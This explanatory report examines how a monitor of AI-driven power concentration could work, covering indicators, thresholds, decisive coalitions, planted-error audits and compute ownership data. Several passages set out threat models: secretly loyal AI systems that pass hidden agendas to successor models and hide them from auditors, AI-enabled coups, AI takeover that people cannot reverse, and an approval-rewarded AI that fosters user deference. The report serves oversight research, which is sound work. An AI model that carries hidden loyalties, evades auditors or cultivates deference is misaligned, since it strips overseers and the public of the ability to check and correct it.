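# Designing dashboards and action thresholds for monitoring AI power concentration

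## What a monitor of AI power concentration would do

A monitor of AI power concentration would track whether AI is helping one actor, or a small group, to gain power that others can no longer effectively contest. The actor might be the leadership of an AI company, a head of state or a whole government. The people running it would collect data on who controls advanced AI and how they use it, publish regular readings, and issue a warning when a reading passed a threshold they had set in advance. Nobody appears to run such a monitor yet, but several organisations publish figures it could use, and researchers have proposed designs for parts of it.

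### Power, and extreme concentrations of it

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can get their way even when others resist. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), described it as a relation between two people in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl suggested measuring it as the probability that B does the thing when A pushes for it, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. For example, if a regulator would drop a rule with probability 0.2 if nobody intervened, and with probability 0.7 if the head of an AI company demanded it, the executive's power over the regulator on that matter is 0.5.

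Weber's definition of power includes power that its holder has never used. Dahl's definition requires cases in which one person pressured another and the other gave in, plus a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can directly observe either kind of power in the head of an AI company, so a monitor has to rely on indicators, which are observable quantities or events that serve as evidence about something hidden.

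Stead and Hobbs build on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They accept that monopolies and authoritarian regimes already do serious harm, but reserve the word "extreme" for a scenario in which AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

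Acquisition can come through uneven access to the best models. One developer or country might pull ahead slowly, or quickly if its AI starts improving itself, or someone might gain access overnight by hacking or seizing the systems. Acquisition can also come through hardware. Stead and Hobbs note that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Or an actor can combine AI with something it already has, as a government might with its security services. Disempowerment may then be political, economic, military or epistemic (meaning control over what people know and believe). Entrenchment can follow when leaders stop needing other people. Heads of state have needed generals and officials, companies have needed senior staff, and both have needed workers. Leaders who could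 replace these people with AI would have much less reason to keep anyone else content. Power can also become entrenched if a lead in AI reinforces itself until no rival country or company can challenge it. It can also happen if values in AI systems persist where a human ruler would have died or changed, or if a society depends on AI systems it has no alternative to.

This framework creates a timing problem for a monitor. Evidence of acquisition arrives early but is weak, because most firms with a large market share will never disempower anybody. Evidence of entrenchment would be strong but would probably come too late to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that one also has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. A monitor therefore has to watch courts,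 legislatures, company boards and the press as well as AI developers.

The monitor also has to be able to show that power is staying dispersed or becoming less concentrated. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%, and that commercial competition could keep strong models spread among many actors. Indicators that can only go up could not show whether competition is having that effect.

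### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the narrower question of how a very small group could use AI to seize a state. They identify three risk factors.

A monitor would watch for three ways AI could concentrate power. The first is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Robots and AI officials that obey a single person would remove that check. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the law and the public while working for someone's hidden agenda. A chief executive might order a company's AI workers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until one of them controlled military equipment. The third is exclusive access,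 where only a few people can use a powerful AI capability, such as superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Exclusive access makes the other two factors worse. A head of state could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could use its research skill to hide AI systems' loyalties from auditors. The April 2025 paper said that all three factors depended on AI far more capable than any then available, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments or militaries to have deployed AI.

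Some of these factors are much easier to observe than others. Outsiders can sometimes see procurement contracts and chains of command. Although they cannot count secret loyalties, they can count the audits done to detect them. Exclusive access leaves a record of dates, so it is a convenient example of how a monitor would work.

### From raw data to a response

AI developers normally use a new model before anyone else can. A simple indicator, used here as an example, is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and outsiders' first access to it. This delay matters for power because, as *Beware delaying public deployment* explains, a long one leaves fewer people with access to the most advanced capabilities and makes progress more likely to outpace society's ability to understand and react.

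The raw data are dates, such as those for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff could use a first early version from 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and said it would not make it generally available.

Turning dates into an indicator requires rules for when to start and stop counting, and reasonable people choose different ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions of internal deployment. Meta's covers models that only its own personnel can use, while another allows for a few outside experts. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count a model as internally deployed whenever it does privileged work such as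 AI research, even if the public can use it too.

When the clock stops matters more than when it starts. If the partners count as outsiders, the Mythos lag was 42 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count them, because such limited access misses most of the benefits of a public release. By that rule, the clock was still running after four months. Fable, a related Anthropic model for the public, complicates the measurement further. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, treats Fable's release as the one that should have accompanied the internal use of Mythos, but others might say that releasing a different model cannot stop the clock.

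An indicator with clear rules can still mislead. Patel observes that as AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of weeks corresponds to a larger difference in capability. A monitor could measure that difference instead. Brinton did so in *If it's not safe for the public*, using a published chart of Anthropic's models, and found an average gap of about 5 points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. Developers can also shorten the lag without sharing much. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their strongest model for internal use and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, which a careless monitor would record as a prompt release. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns more generally that one metric can show a gap growing while a similar one shows it shrinking,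 so choosing a metric is a substantive decision about what matters.

No single indicator will be enough to make the case, so the monitor would track the lag alongside others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to such models. A dashboard shows readings like these side by side, while a composite index combines them into one score by stated rules. The single score is easier to quote, but changes in it are harder to interpret.

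A threshold is a value or event, fixed in advance, at which the monitor issues a warning or someone considers a response. Suppose the monitor issues a warning when a company has used a model internally for 90 days without releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months, which would have triggered a warning. Yet OpenAI reported spending that time on safety research, risk assessment and further development, and few people would now call it an attempt to escape all control. The warning would have been a false alarm, meaning a warning when the danger was not present. Now suppose a company releases its model after 30 days, but has already let three executives use it to win control of a ministry. The monitor would issue no warning even though the danger was present, which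 is called a missed warning. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better indicators reduce both.

People with unusually deep access to the evidence can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This has already happened with a threshold for AI that automates AI research, rather than one for power concentration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

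The host, the institution that runs the monitor, would then issue the warning. A useful warning would give the reading, its margin of doubt and any innocent explanation the host knows of. The response is what other people do next: a legislature asks questions, a regulator orders an audit, or a developer lets independent testers in. A response could also limit how a developer uses a new model, without forcing its release. Patel describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have the model for at least 90 days before such use begins. Anthropic has promised a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,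 considers hopelessly short. These rules would apply to every frontier model, with or without a warning, but a monitor's designers could instead apply them only when a reading crosses the threshold.

### What each use of a reading requires

People could use the same figure of 42 days to inform the public, prompt an inquiry or trigger a response. Each use requires better evidence than the one before because a mistake does more harm.

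To inform the public, a reading must be accurate and reproducible by someone else following the same rules, but it need not suggest wrongdoing. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* shows that this kind of work is feasible. It compiled 375 model releases from 2018 to 2026 to measure how often European users had to wait. The dates in Anthropic's document are enough to publish a Mythos lag, provided the host explains who counted as an outsider. If the figure is wrong, the host publishes a correction.

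An inquiry takes up the company's and the investigators' time and casts some suspicion, so the host should be able to show that the reading is unusual and has no obvious explanation. It does not need proof, because the inquiry is meant to find out what is happening. For the lag, investigators would ask why the developer is holding the model back and who is using it in the meantime. The motive may be caution. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies worry about releasing what they have built, in which case some lags might never end. Investigators also need to see more than the public does. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative, so readers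 of the published version cannot check the reasoning.

The host would have to do much more to justify a response that restricts someone. It would have to verify the dates independently, settle the definitions before the case arose, address the developer's explanation, and show that the response is proportionate to the danger. Anthropic held Mythos back because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An order to release it immediately might have spread access to power, but it might also have helped many criminals attack those systems.

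A serious argument against setting the standard of evidence too high is that if power becomes entrenched in Stead and Hobbs's sense, nobody can correct a missed warning afterwards, whereas a company can usually recover from an unnecessary audit. It seems sensible to require less evidence for responses that are easier to undo, so that moderate evidence is enough to let outside testers in but suspending a company's work takes strong evidence. That leaves open how to weigh missed warnings against unnecessary responses in numbers, and whether a response should be mandatory or only recommended when a threshold is crossed.

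The three uses also interfere with each other. A monitor that relies on companies to volunteer the dates when they began using a model internally may stop receiving them once a date can lead to a penalty. Delaney and colleagues note that the length of internal use is already often unknown for recent models. For GPT-5, OpenAI's documents show only that METR had access for three weeks before release, and internal testing may have begun earlier.

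### What exists and what is only proposed

Existing research measures things related to AI power concentration, but not power concentration itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones, and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates how unevenly business ties are spread among AI companies. The network has a Gini coefficient of 0.835, where 0 means the ties are spread equally and values near 1 mean that a few firms have nearly all of them. Concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026. These results describe the market, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone can still resist the firms at its centre.

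Other work comes closer to measuring power but does not measure it. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot results for an index of how much the people affected by AI can shape it. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who is asking. It does not measure whether power has become concentrated. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, has outlined possible indicators of that system's dependence on a few AI providers.

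Much of the rest has only been proposed, including an AI Power Disparity Index and the templates that Delaney, Charnock and their colleagues offer for reporting on internal models. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for such reports, so even the simple lag in the example depends on what each company decides to publish. The largest gap is that no government or group of developers appears to have agreed which reading on power concentration would oblige anyone to act. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time.

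## Proposals for measuring power in the age of AI

Anyone measuring power in the age of AI first has to decide whose power to measure, and over whom. Some researchers compare institutions, such as technology companies and governments. Others compare humans as a whole with AI systems, but this is of limited use for monitoring power concentration because one person could take control of AI from everyone else while it remained under human control. Only a few look directly for a small group gaining power relative to everyone else.

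### Power between institutions

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite index of how power is shifting among the people and institutions that shape AI. Because it builds on Dahl's definition, it would measure a company's power only in relation to specified other actors. For each pair of actors, A and B, it would describe A's bases (the resources A could draw on), A's means (how A uses them), the scope (which parts of B's behaviour A can affect), the degree (how much A changes the probability of each action by B), and the costs to each side.

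Suppose a technology company offers a university department cheap access to its best model. The company's bases are the model and its computing power, and its means is the offer. The scope might include what the department studies and what it publishes about the company. If the offer cuts the probability of a critical audit from 0.4 to 0.1, the degree for that action is 0.3. The offer costs the company little. The paper's text defines the cost to the department as the cost of complying, but a diagram labels it the cost of refusing. Anyone building an index would have to choose one definition. A department that could not survive without the model would lose almost nothing by complying, but refusing would ruin it, and the company's hold over the department comes from that cost of refusing.

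Kim and colleagues begin with four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society, which includes the general public. Each has some power over the others. Universities train the people companies hire, governments pass laws and buy AI, and campaigners can audit companies or sue them. Their informal first assessment is that the biggest disparities are between the technology sector and the other groups, and that the technology sector is gaining power.

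That reading is a judgement about recent trends, because the index has no scores yet. The paper provides a theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on composite indices. It leaves issues such as missing data and weighting for later.

The proposed way to choose the indicators is the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, revising their answers after reading a summary of the whole panel's. In the first round, the experts would say whether the index makes sense at all. In later rounds, they would settle how to divide the groups, what to measure, where to find the data and who should publish the results, continuing until their answers stopped changing. Anonymity is especially useful here because the panellists would have power over one another. A campaigner, for example, might hesitate to contradict a well-known professor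 or a company that funds their field.

A panel could give stable answers and still have chosen poor indicators. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if experts recruit other experts, the panel may fill up with people who already agree, and they suggest deliberately adding members to correct this. Their plan also gives technology companies a say in how their own power is measured. Excluding the companies would deprive the panel of knowledge that outsiders lack, but the host should at least publish which indicators each group supported.

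The finished index would have three outputs: a power profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors, and a written report on what the numbers leave out. The index is meant to track how the balance of power changes. Equal power is not the goal, since the proposal holds that governments should arguably have more power over regulation than companies do. Someone would still have to judge which changes are bad, because a government could gain power over AI companies through an effective regulator or through a president who had brought the companies under personal control.

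The main weakness of this design for monitoring power concentration is that it compares groups. Kim and colleagues would allow the technology sector to be split into individual companies, but the design could still miss a chief executive taking control from a company's board, because that might not change the company's power over anyone else. They also focus on power that actors exercise rather than capacities they merely hold, so an automated army that had never received an illegal order would count only as one of a government's bases of power.

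### Who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, start from individual decisions instead. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a matter if they all agree. It is minimal if removing any one member would take away that ability. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and whether those members are people or AI systems.

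For example, a five-member board that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members can pass a decision and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

| AI votes | Human votes | Coalitions with only humans | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
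| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A rule requiring a human in every minimal coalition would allow two AI votes on this board but not three, because three would form an all-AI coalition that the two remaining humans could not outvote. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, and set each level according to what legitimacy and reversibility require in that area.

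A monitor could get an earlier warning by counting the coalitions that contain only humans. Their number drops from ten to four when the board gives AI one vote and to one when it gives AI two, while the number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero until AI has three votes.

Moon and Boudreaux think human agency could erode in three ways. The first is AI enfranchisement, which means giving votes to AI. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part, as when a ministry that needed five signatures on a contract starts to need only one. The third is agenda control, in which AI decides which options people get to consider. If an AI system cuts 200 job applicants to three before a human board votes, all ten minimal coalitions still consist of humans, although the AI has rejected 197 people. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda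 control the subtlest of the mechanisms, since people would not know which options they had lost. Dahl's critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep a subject from being debated. Counting coalitions does not measure this kind of power, so an evaluator would also have to sample what the AI discarded.

In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition need not consist of AI. Giving all the seats on the five-vote board to AI systems would not be enough to reach this state, because ten different groups of three could still form. Social choice theorists call a society ruled by one such coalition an oligarchy, and *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) notes that each member of the ruling coalition can block a decision. If the coalition has only one member,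 that member is a dictator.

This makes RAND's model more relevant to power concentration than its focus on humans and AI suggests, but only if the person applying it knows whom each AI obeys. Suppose the board has two AI votes, and both always follow one of its three human members. That member controls three of the five votes and decides everything alone, so the board has one minimal coalition with one member, which is the terminal state. An observer who treated the AI systems as independent voters would instead record ten minimal coalitions, each with a human in it, and conclude that the board met its participation rule. A participation threshold therefore gives no protection against secretly loyal AI unless someone also audits for loyalty.

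Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave the terminal state. If AI systems were in charge, they would have to agree to hand power back. People might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. He and Moon therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise to do so. An office could test this fairly cheaply by working without its AI systems for a week.

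RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. An existing test, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025), evaluates how well AI assistants support human agency. It measures the assistant's behaviour, though, and an assistant could treat every user respectfully while an employer used the same model to remove half the people from a decision.

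### Human influence across a society

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from single decisions to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it. People have influence through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them. A state funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to care whether they can work and will cooperate. If it came to rely on taxes on AI profits instead, that reason would weaken. These losses of influence could reinforce one another, because companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money to change laws and public opinion.

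To follow this process, researchers need to measure how much institutions still depend on people. Possible measures include the share of public revenue that comes from taxing work, the share of official decisions that people make, and AI's role in cultural production and companionship. Storm's public tracker, *Tracking AI Influence*, is a start. This small dashboard shows key indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems beside a feed of recent news. The news gives readers context but is poor evidence of a trend, because the number of stories also depends on journalists' interest. The tracker covers AI's influence over society, so a rise in its indicators would not show which people or companies had gained.

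A tracker must also separate current conditions from predictions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's effective influence at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses a separate quantity for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. People in a country might have little influence now but still be able to recover it through courts and elections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A tracker's host can publish a reading without making that assumption, but probably can't set a threshold without it, because how early to warn depends on how fast conditions are likely to change.

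### Signs that a small group is pulling ahead

Tom Davidson's list of indicators fits the problem of power concentration most closely. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reproduces the 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview in which he gave it. The interviewer asked what people could measure or track to see whether an AI-enabled coup was becoming more likely. Davidson said he did not have an "amazing answer" but suggested quite a few indicators.

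Davidson proposes several measures that concern AI companies. One is the gap in capability between the leading developers, and between them and open-source models. Another is whether companies share their strongest capabilities with the public or, failing that, with several trusted institutions. For example, a company with an AI that was unusually good at political strategy could offer it to both main US parties and to different parts of the government. He would also track the revenue and wealth of individual AI companies.

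Davidson would also measure how far the government and the military have automated their work, and how well the AI systems they use resist breaking the law or helping someone seize power. He would check whether Congress, the courts or the public can find out how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities, such as AI that designs weapons. This oversight need not be public, and for weapons research he thinks it probably should not be. He would add the measures of democratic health that social scientists already collect, including those for free elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance.

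Elsewhere in the interview, Davidson describes a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace people in government and the military. Until then, a leader still depends on the people who work with the AI. An indicator such as "percentage of military tasks automated" could therefore rise from 20% to 80% while soldiers could still refuse orders, and the last few percentage points could matter more than all the earlier ones. A monitor would do better to identify the jobs a coup depends on and check whether people who could refuse still do them.

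He also expects that the danger may emerge and be resolved within four years, with no election in between. An annual composite index based on the previous year's data would yield only a few readings in that time. Davidson says the most important thing to watch is probably how good AI is at AI research, since this could make the other capabilities arrive suddenly. Tracking it helps indicate how much time remains but doesn't show who is gaining power.

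He estimates the risk for the United States at about 10% over 30 years, compared with roughly 2% if he ignored AI. He makes clear that this is a guess. It rests largely on his expectation of rapid AI progress and weak limits on companies and the president. Nobody has shown that his indicators predict coups, and there has been no AI-enabled coup to test them on.

*AI-amplified democratic backsliding* (Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot project that rates 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to AI making their politics more authoritarian. The project combines 117 indicators under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. Denmark scores best at 86.2 and China worst at 28.6, and the ten highest scores all belong to liberal democracies.

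Only 29 of the 117 indicators are specific to AI, while the other 88 measure the health of democracy in general. Snell and colleagues included the general indicators partly so that a given level of AI capability would count more heavily against an authoritarian state than against a democracy, since a ruler with few constraints can do more harm with the same tools. But this also means the ranking may largely repeat what older democracy indices already report. Comparing it with those indices would show how much the AI indicators add. Snell and colleagues also say that their pilot does not yet cover the use of AI within the executive branch, so it misses the simplest route to a coup on Davidson's account, an AI workforce loyal only to the head of state.

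### Why using AI is not the same as losing power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to many of these measures. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power that matters, and many would say they had gained some. Measures of AI adoption don't distinguish a programmer who can now build things they never could before from an official who signs whatever the AI produces.

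The objection is strongest against trackers of AI's general influence, because most of what they can easily count is AI use. It also applies to the trends Boudreaux suggests watching: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. A falling override rate, for example, could equally mean that people have stopped checking the recommendations or that the AI has stopped making mistakes.

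The objection applies less to Kim and colleagues, since their measure of degree requires B's behaviour to change because of A. But bases such as money and computing power are much easier to count than changes in probability, and an index built mostly from bases would be open to the same objection. Davidson partly answers it by pairing automation with guardrails and transparency, though a company's revenue can also grow simply because it sells something useful. The objection also has less force against RAND's model, in which an AI with a vote has authority and not just users. But it still applies when the analyst has to decide whether a human who always follows the AI's advice counts as a human vote.

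Researchers who have tried to define loss of power precisely disagree about that last case. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever an AI adviser says. If a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one 0, someone who would always choose well alone can guarantee 1. If they follow the AI automatically 30% of the time, they can guarantee an average of only 0.7, because the worst possible adviser could spoil all of those choices. At 60%, they can guarantee 0.4. They lose this power even if the adviser is excellent, because Oberman measures what the adviser could do rather than what it does.

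In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define disempowerment by its outcomes. An interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Deferring to someone else or losing a skill need not do any of these. For example, they do not consider a person who has GPS less empowered for no longer being able to navigate by the stars. Oberman also uses navigation as an example but reaches a different conclusion. A driver asks an assistant for directions, gradually stops checking them, and after a year could not find the way alone. For Oberman, the driver has lost something, even though the driver's goals never changed.

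Sharma and colleagues' definition is more sensible for deciding whether an AI product is good for its users, but Oberman's is better suited to measuring power concentration. If millions of people or a whole civil service follow one AI adviser without checking its advice, whoever controls it can redirect them later, even if no harm has occurred before then.

A related reply to the objection about programmers is that satisfied users can lose influence as easily as unhappy ones. Programmers may be delighted with an AI that writes all their code, and may be using it exactly as they wish. But if their employer could carry on without them, they can no longer stop a project they think is wrong by refusing to work on it. Kulveit and colleagues and Davidson both expect people to lose this kind of influence. Adoption figures are still worth collecting, as long as the monitor uses them to decide where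 to look and then asks what would happen if the people involved refused.

### Planting errors to test human overseers

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests several ways to tell empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, or ask whether they feel less powerful. They could test whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the image they have in mind has more power than one who keeps generating images until something looks good.

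A known weakness of self-reports is that users may approve of a conversation at the time and regret it later. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Some users later regretted following the AI, including people who had sent personal messages it had written for them, but a survey taken straight after the conversation would probably have recorded them as satisfied.

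The most useful suggestion is to test the human overseers. An auditor mixes bad recommendations in with the AI's own and counts how many the overseers catch. Suppose a benefits office overrides its AI in only 1% of cases, and an auditor adds 50 bad recommendations to the next 2,000. If the staff catch 47, the override rate is probably low because the AI makes few bad recommendations. If they catch eight, the staff are rubber-stamping, and the office has less human oversight than its organisation chart shows. The auditor also has to count how many sound recommendations the staff reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error, and must be able to withdraw the planted cases before they affect anyone.

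To learn about power concentration, the auditor would have to plant some errors that benefit the people in charge. Staff who notice a wrong date of birth may still approve a contract that illegally favours the minister's allies, either because they do not check for favouritism or because they are afraid to object. The people in charge should not know which cases are planted, and ideally should not choose the auditor.

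A reply to the post points out that testers tend to plant errors they expect and can easily construct. It also notes that oversight can fail even when the overseer spots the problem, because the institution responds slowly or fears legal liability. An audit should follow each flagged case to see whether anyone stopped the decision.

How often the test is repeated also matters. In Oberman's model, following advice makes a person more inclined to follow it again, and an AI rewarded for users' approval can gain by encouraging this if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy includes such encouragement in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Oberman shows that certifying a limit on the AI's influence once, at deployment, gives no useful bound on the eventual loss. RAND's planned audits of new models would have the same gap if nobody repeated them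 after people had grown used to the model. Moon and Boudreaux's separate recommendation to monitor coalitions over time would help close this gap.

### Firms, states and small groups

The proposals cover different parts of the problem, and a monitor could borrow from several of them.

| Proposal | Whose power it compares | A change it could register | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Power Disparity Index (Kim and colleagues) | Technology companies, governments, academia and civil society | A company gains influence over regulators | A chief executive takes control from the board |
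| Decisive coalitions (Moon and Boudreaux) | Humans and AI systems | A decision needs fewer people than before | AI votes secretly follow one person |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | AI and society as a whole | AI takes over more human roles | One company controls most of that AI |
| Backsliding index (Snell and colleagues) | States, by how vulnerable they are | A country's institutions weaken | A head of state automates the civil service |
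| Davidson's list (Cognitive Revolution) | A small group and everyone else | Automation spreads without legal guardrails | Guardrails exist on paper but do not work |

Suppose a president replaces 400 officials who approve public contracts with an AI system that obeys the president's office, and keeps one official to sign the results. The AI Power Disparity Index might not change, because it places the officials and the president in the same group, the government. A tracker of AI's influence would rise, but it would rise just as much if the AI answered to an independent court of auditors. The arrangement would still satisfy a rule that every minimal coalition must include a human, because one person signs. The size of the minimal coalition, which Moon and Boudreaux propose to track, would reveal the change if several officials previously had to agree on each contract and one signature is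 now enough. Davidson's questions about guardrails and oversight would also reveal it. A planted contract that broke the law in the president's favour would show whether the last official could still refuse.

A private company can concentrate power in much the same way, for example by replacing the staff who approve how its most capable model is used. Measuring coalition size and planting errors would work there too, but the auditor would need the company's permission or a legal right to enter. Of the measures on Davidson's list, outsiders can estimate the gap between companies' released models and look up the revenue of publicly traded companies. These measures are also the most open to the objection that business success is not a seizure of power.

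## What can be observed today and what cannot

People monitoring AI power concentration need to know who owns computing power, how far the best internal models are ahead of those available to others, who can command the internal models, how governments use AI, and who depends on which supplier. Public data on these questions vary widely in quality. Estimates of how many AI chips Google owns are public, but hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies knows who can give orders to an unreleased model.

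Data can be missing or unusable for four reasons, each with a different remedy. Some facts are never recorded. For example, a ministry may not count how often its officials overrule an AI system, and a duty to publish the number would not help until it started counting. Some records exist but are secret, such as contracts between AI companies and the cloud companies that rent them chips. Some published figures cannot be compared because the bodies that publish them define their terms too differently. Others are accurate and comparable but come out too late to serve as a warning.

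### Who owns computing power, and who uses it

Estimates of chip ownership are the best data a monitor could get today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google has about 25%, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

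These figures are inferences, because no public register of chip owners exists. Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia tells investors, including that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. It then divides that revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each customer spends on buildings and equipment. Many of the estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch had to adjust them. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from about 11% to about 13%, because an unchanged share would have implied that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. This adjustment is reasonable, but a monitor should not treat the two-point rise it produced as a newly observed change.

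Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in its ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers use instead. By that measure OpenAI probably ranks first, with the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. Both measures matter for power, because a cloud company might be able to cut off a developer, but until it does, the developer decides what the chips do.

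The estimates of use cover only five developers, which together used roughly 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 30% of the world total implied by Google's share. The estimates vary in precision. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time, which it gives as electrical power (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). Google does not say how it divides its chips between Google DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products, so the estimate for DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

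Satellite images provide a check that does not require companies' cooperation. Epoch AI looks for the cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It counts and measures the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The images cannot show who is using the chips inside, and companies often keep this secret.

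On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put coverage at about 15% when the project began in November 2025. A monitor that added up each company's known sites could therefore show a company doubling its capacity when Epoch had only found buildings that were already there. Coverage is best in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. In China, substations are often inside buildings, which makes data centres harder to recognise from above.

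Even these data arrive late. In September 2026, Epoch AI published its estimates of who uses chips, more than eight months after the date they describe. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so sales by this measure had probably almost doubled by publication.

### How far internal models lead

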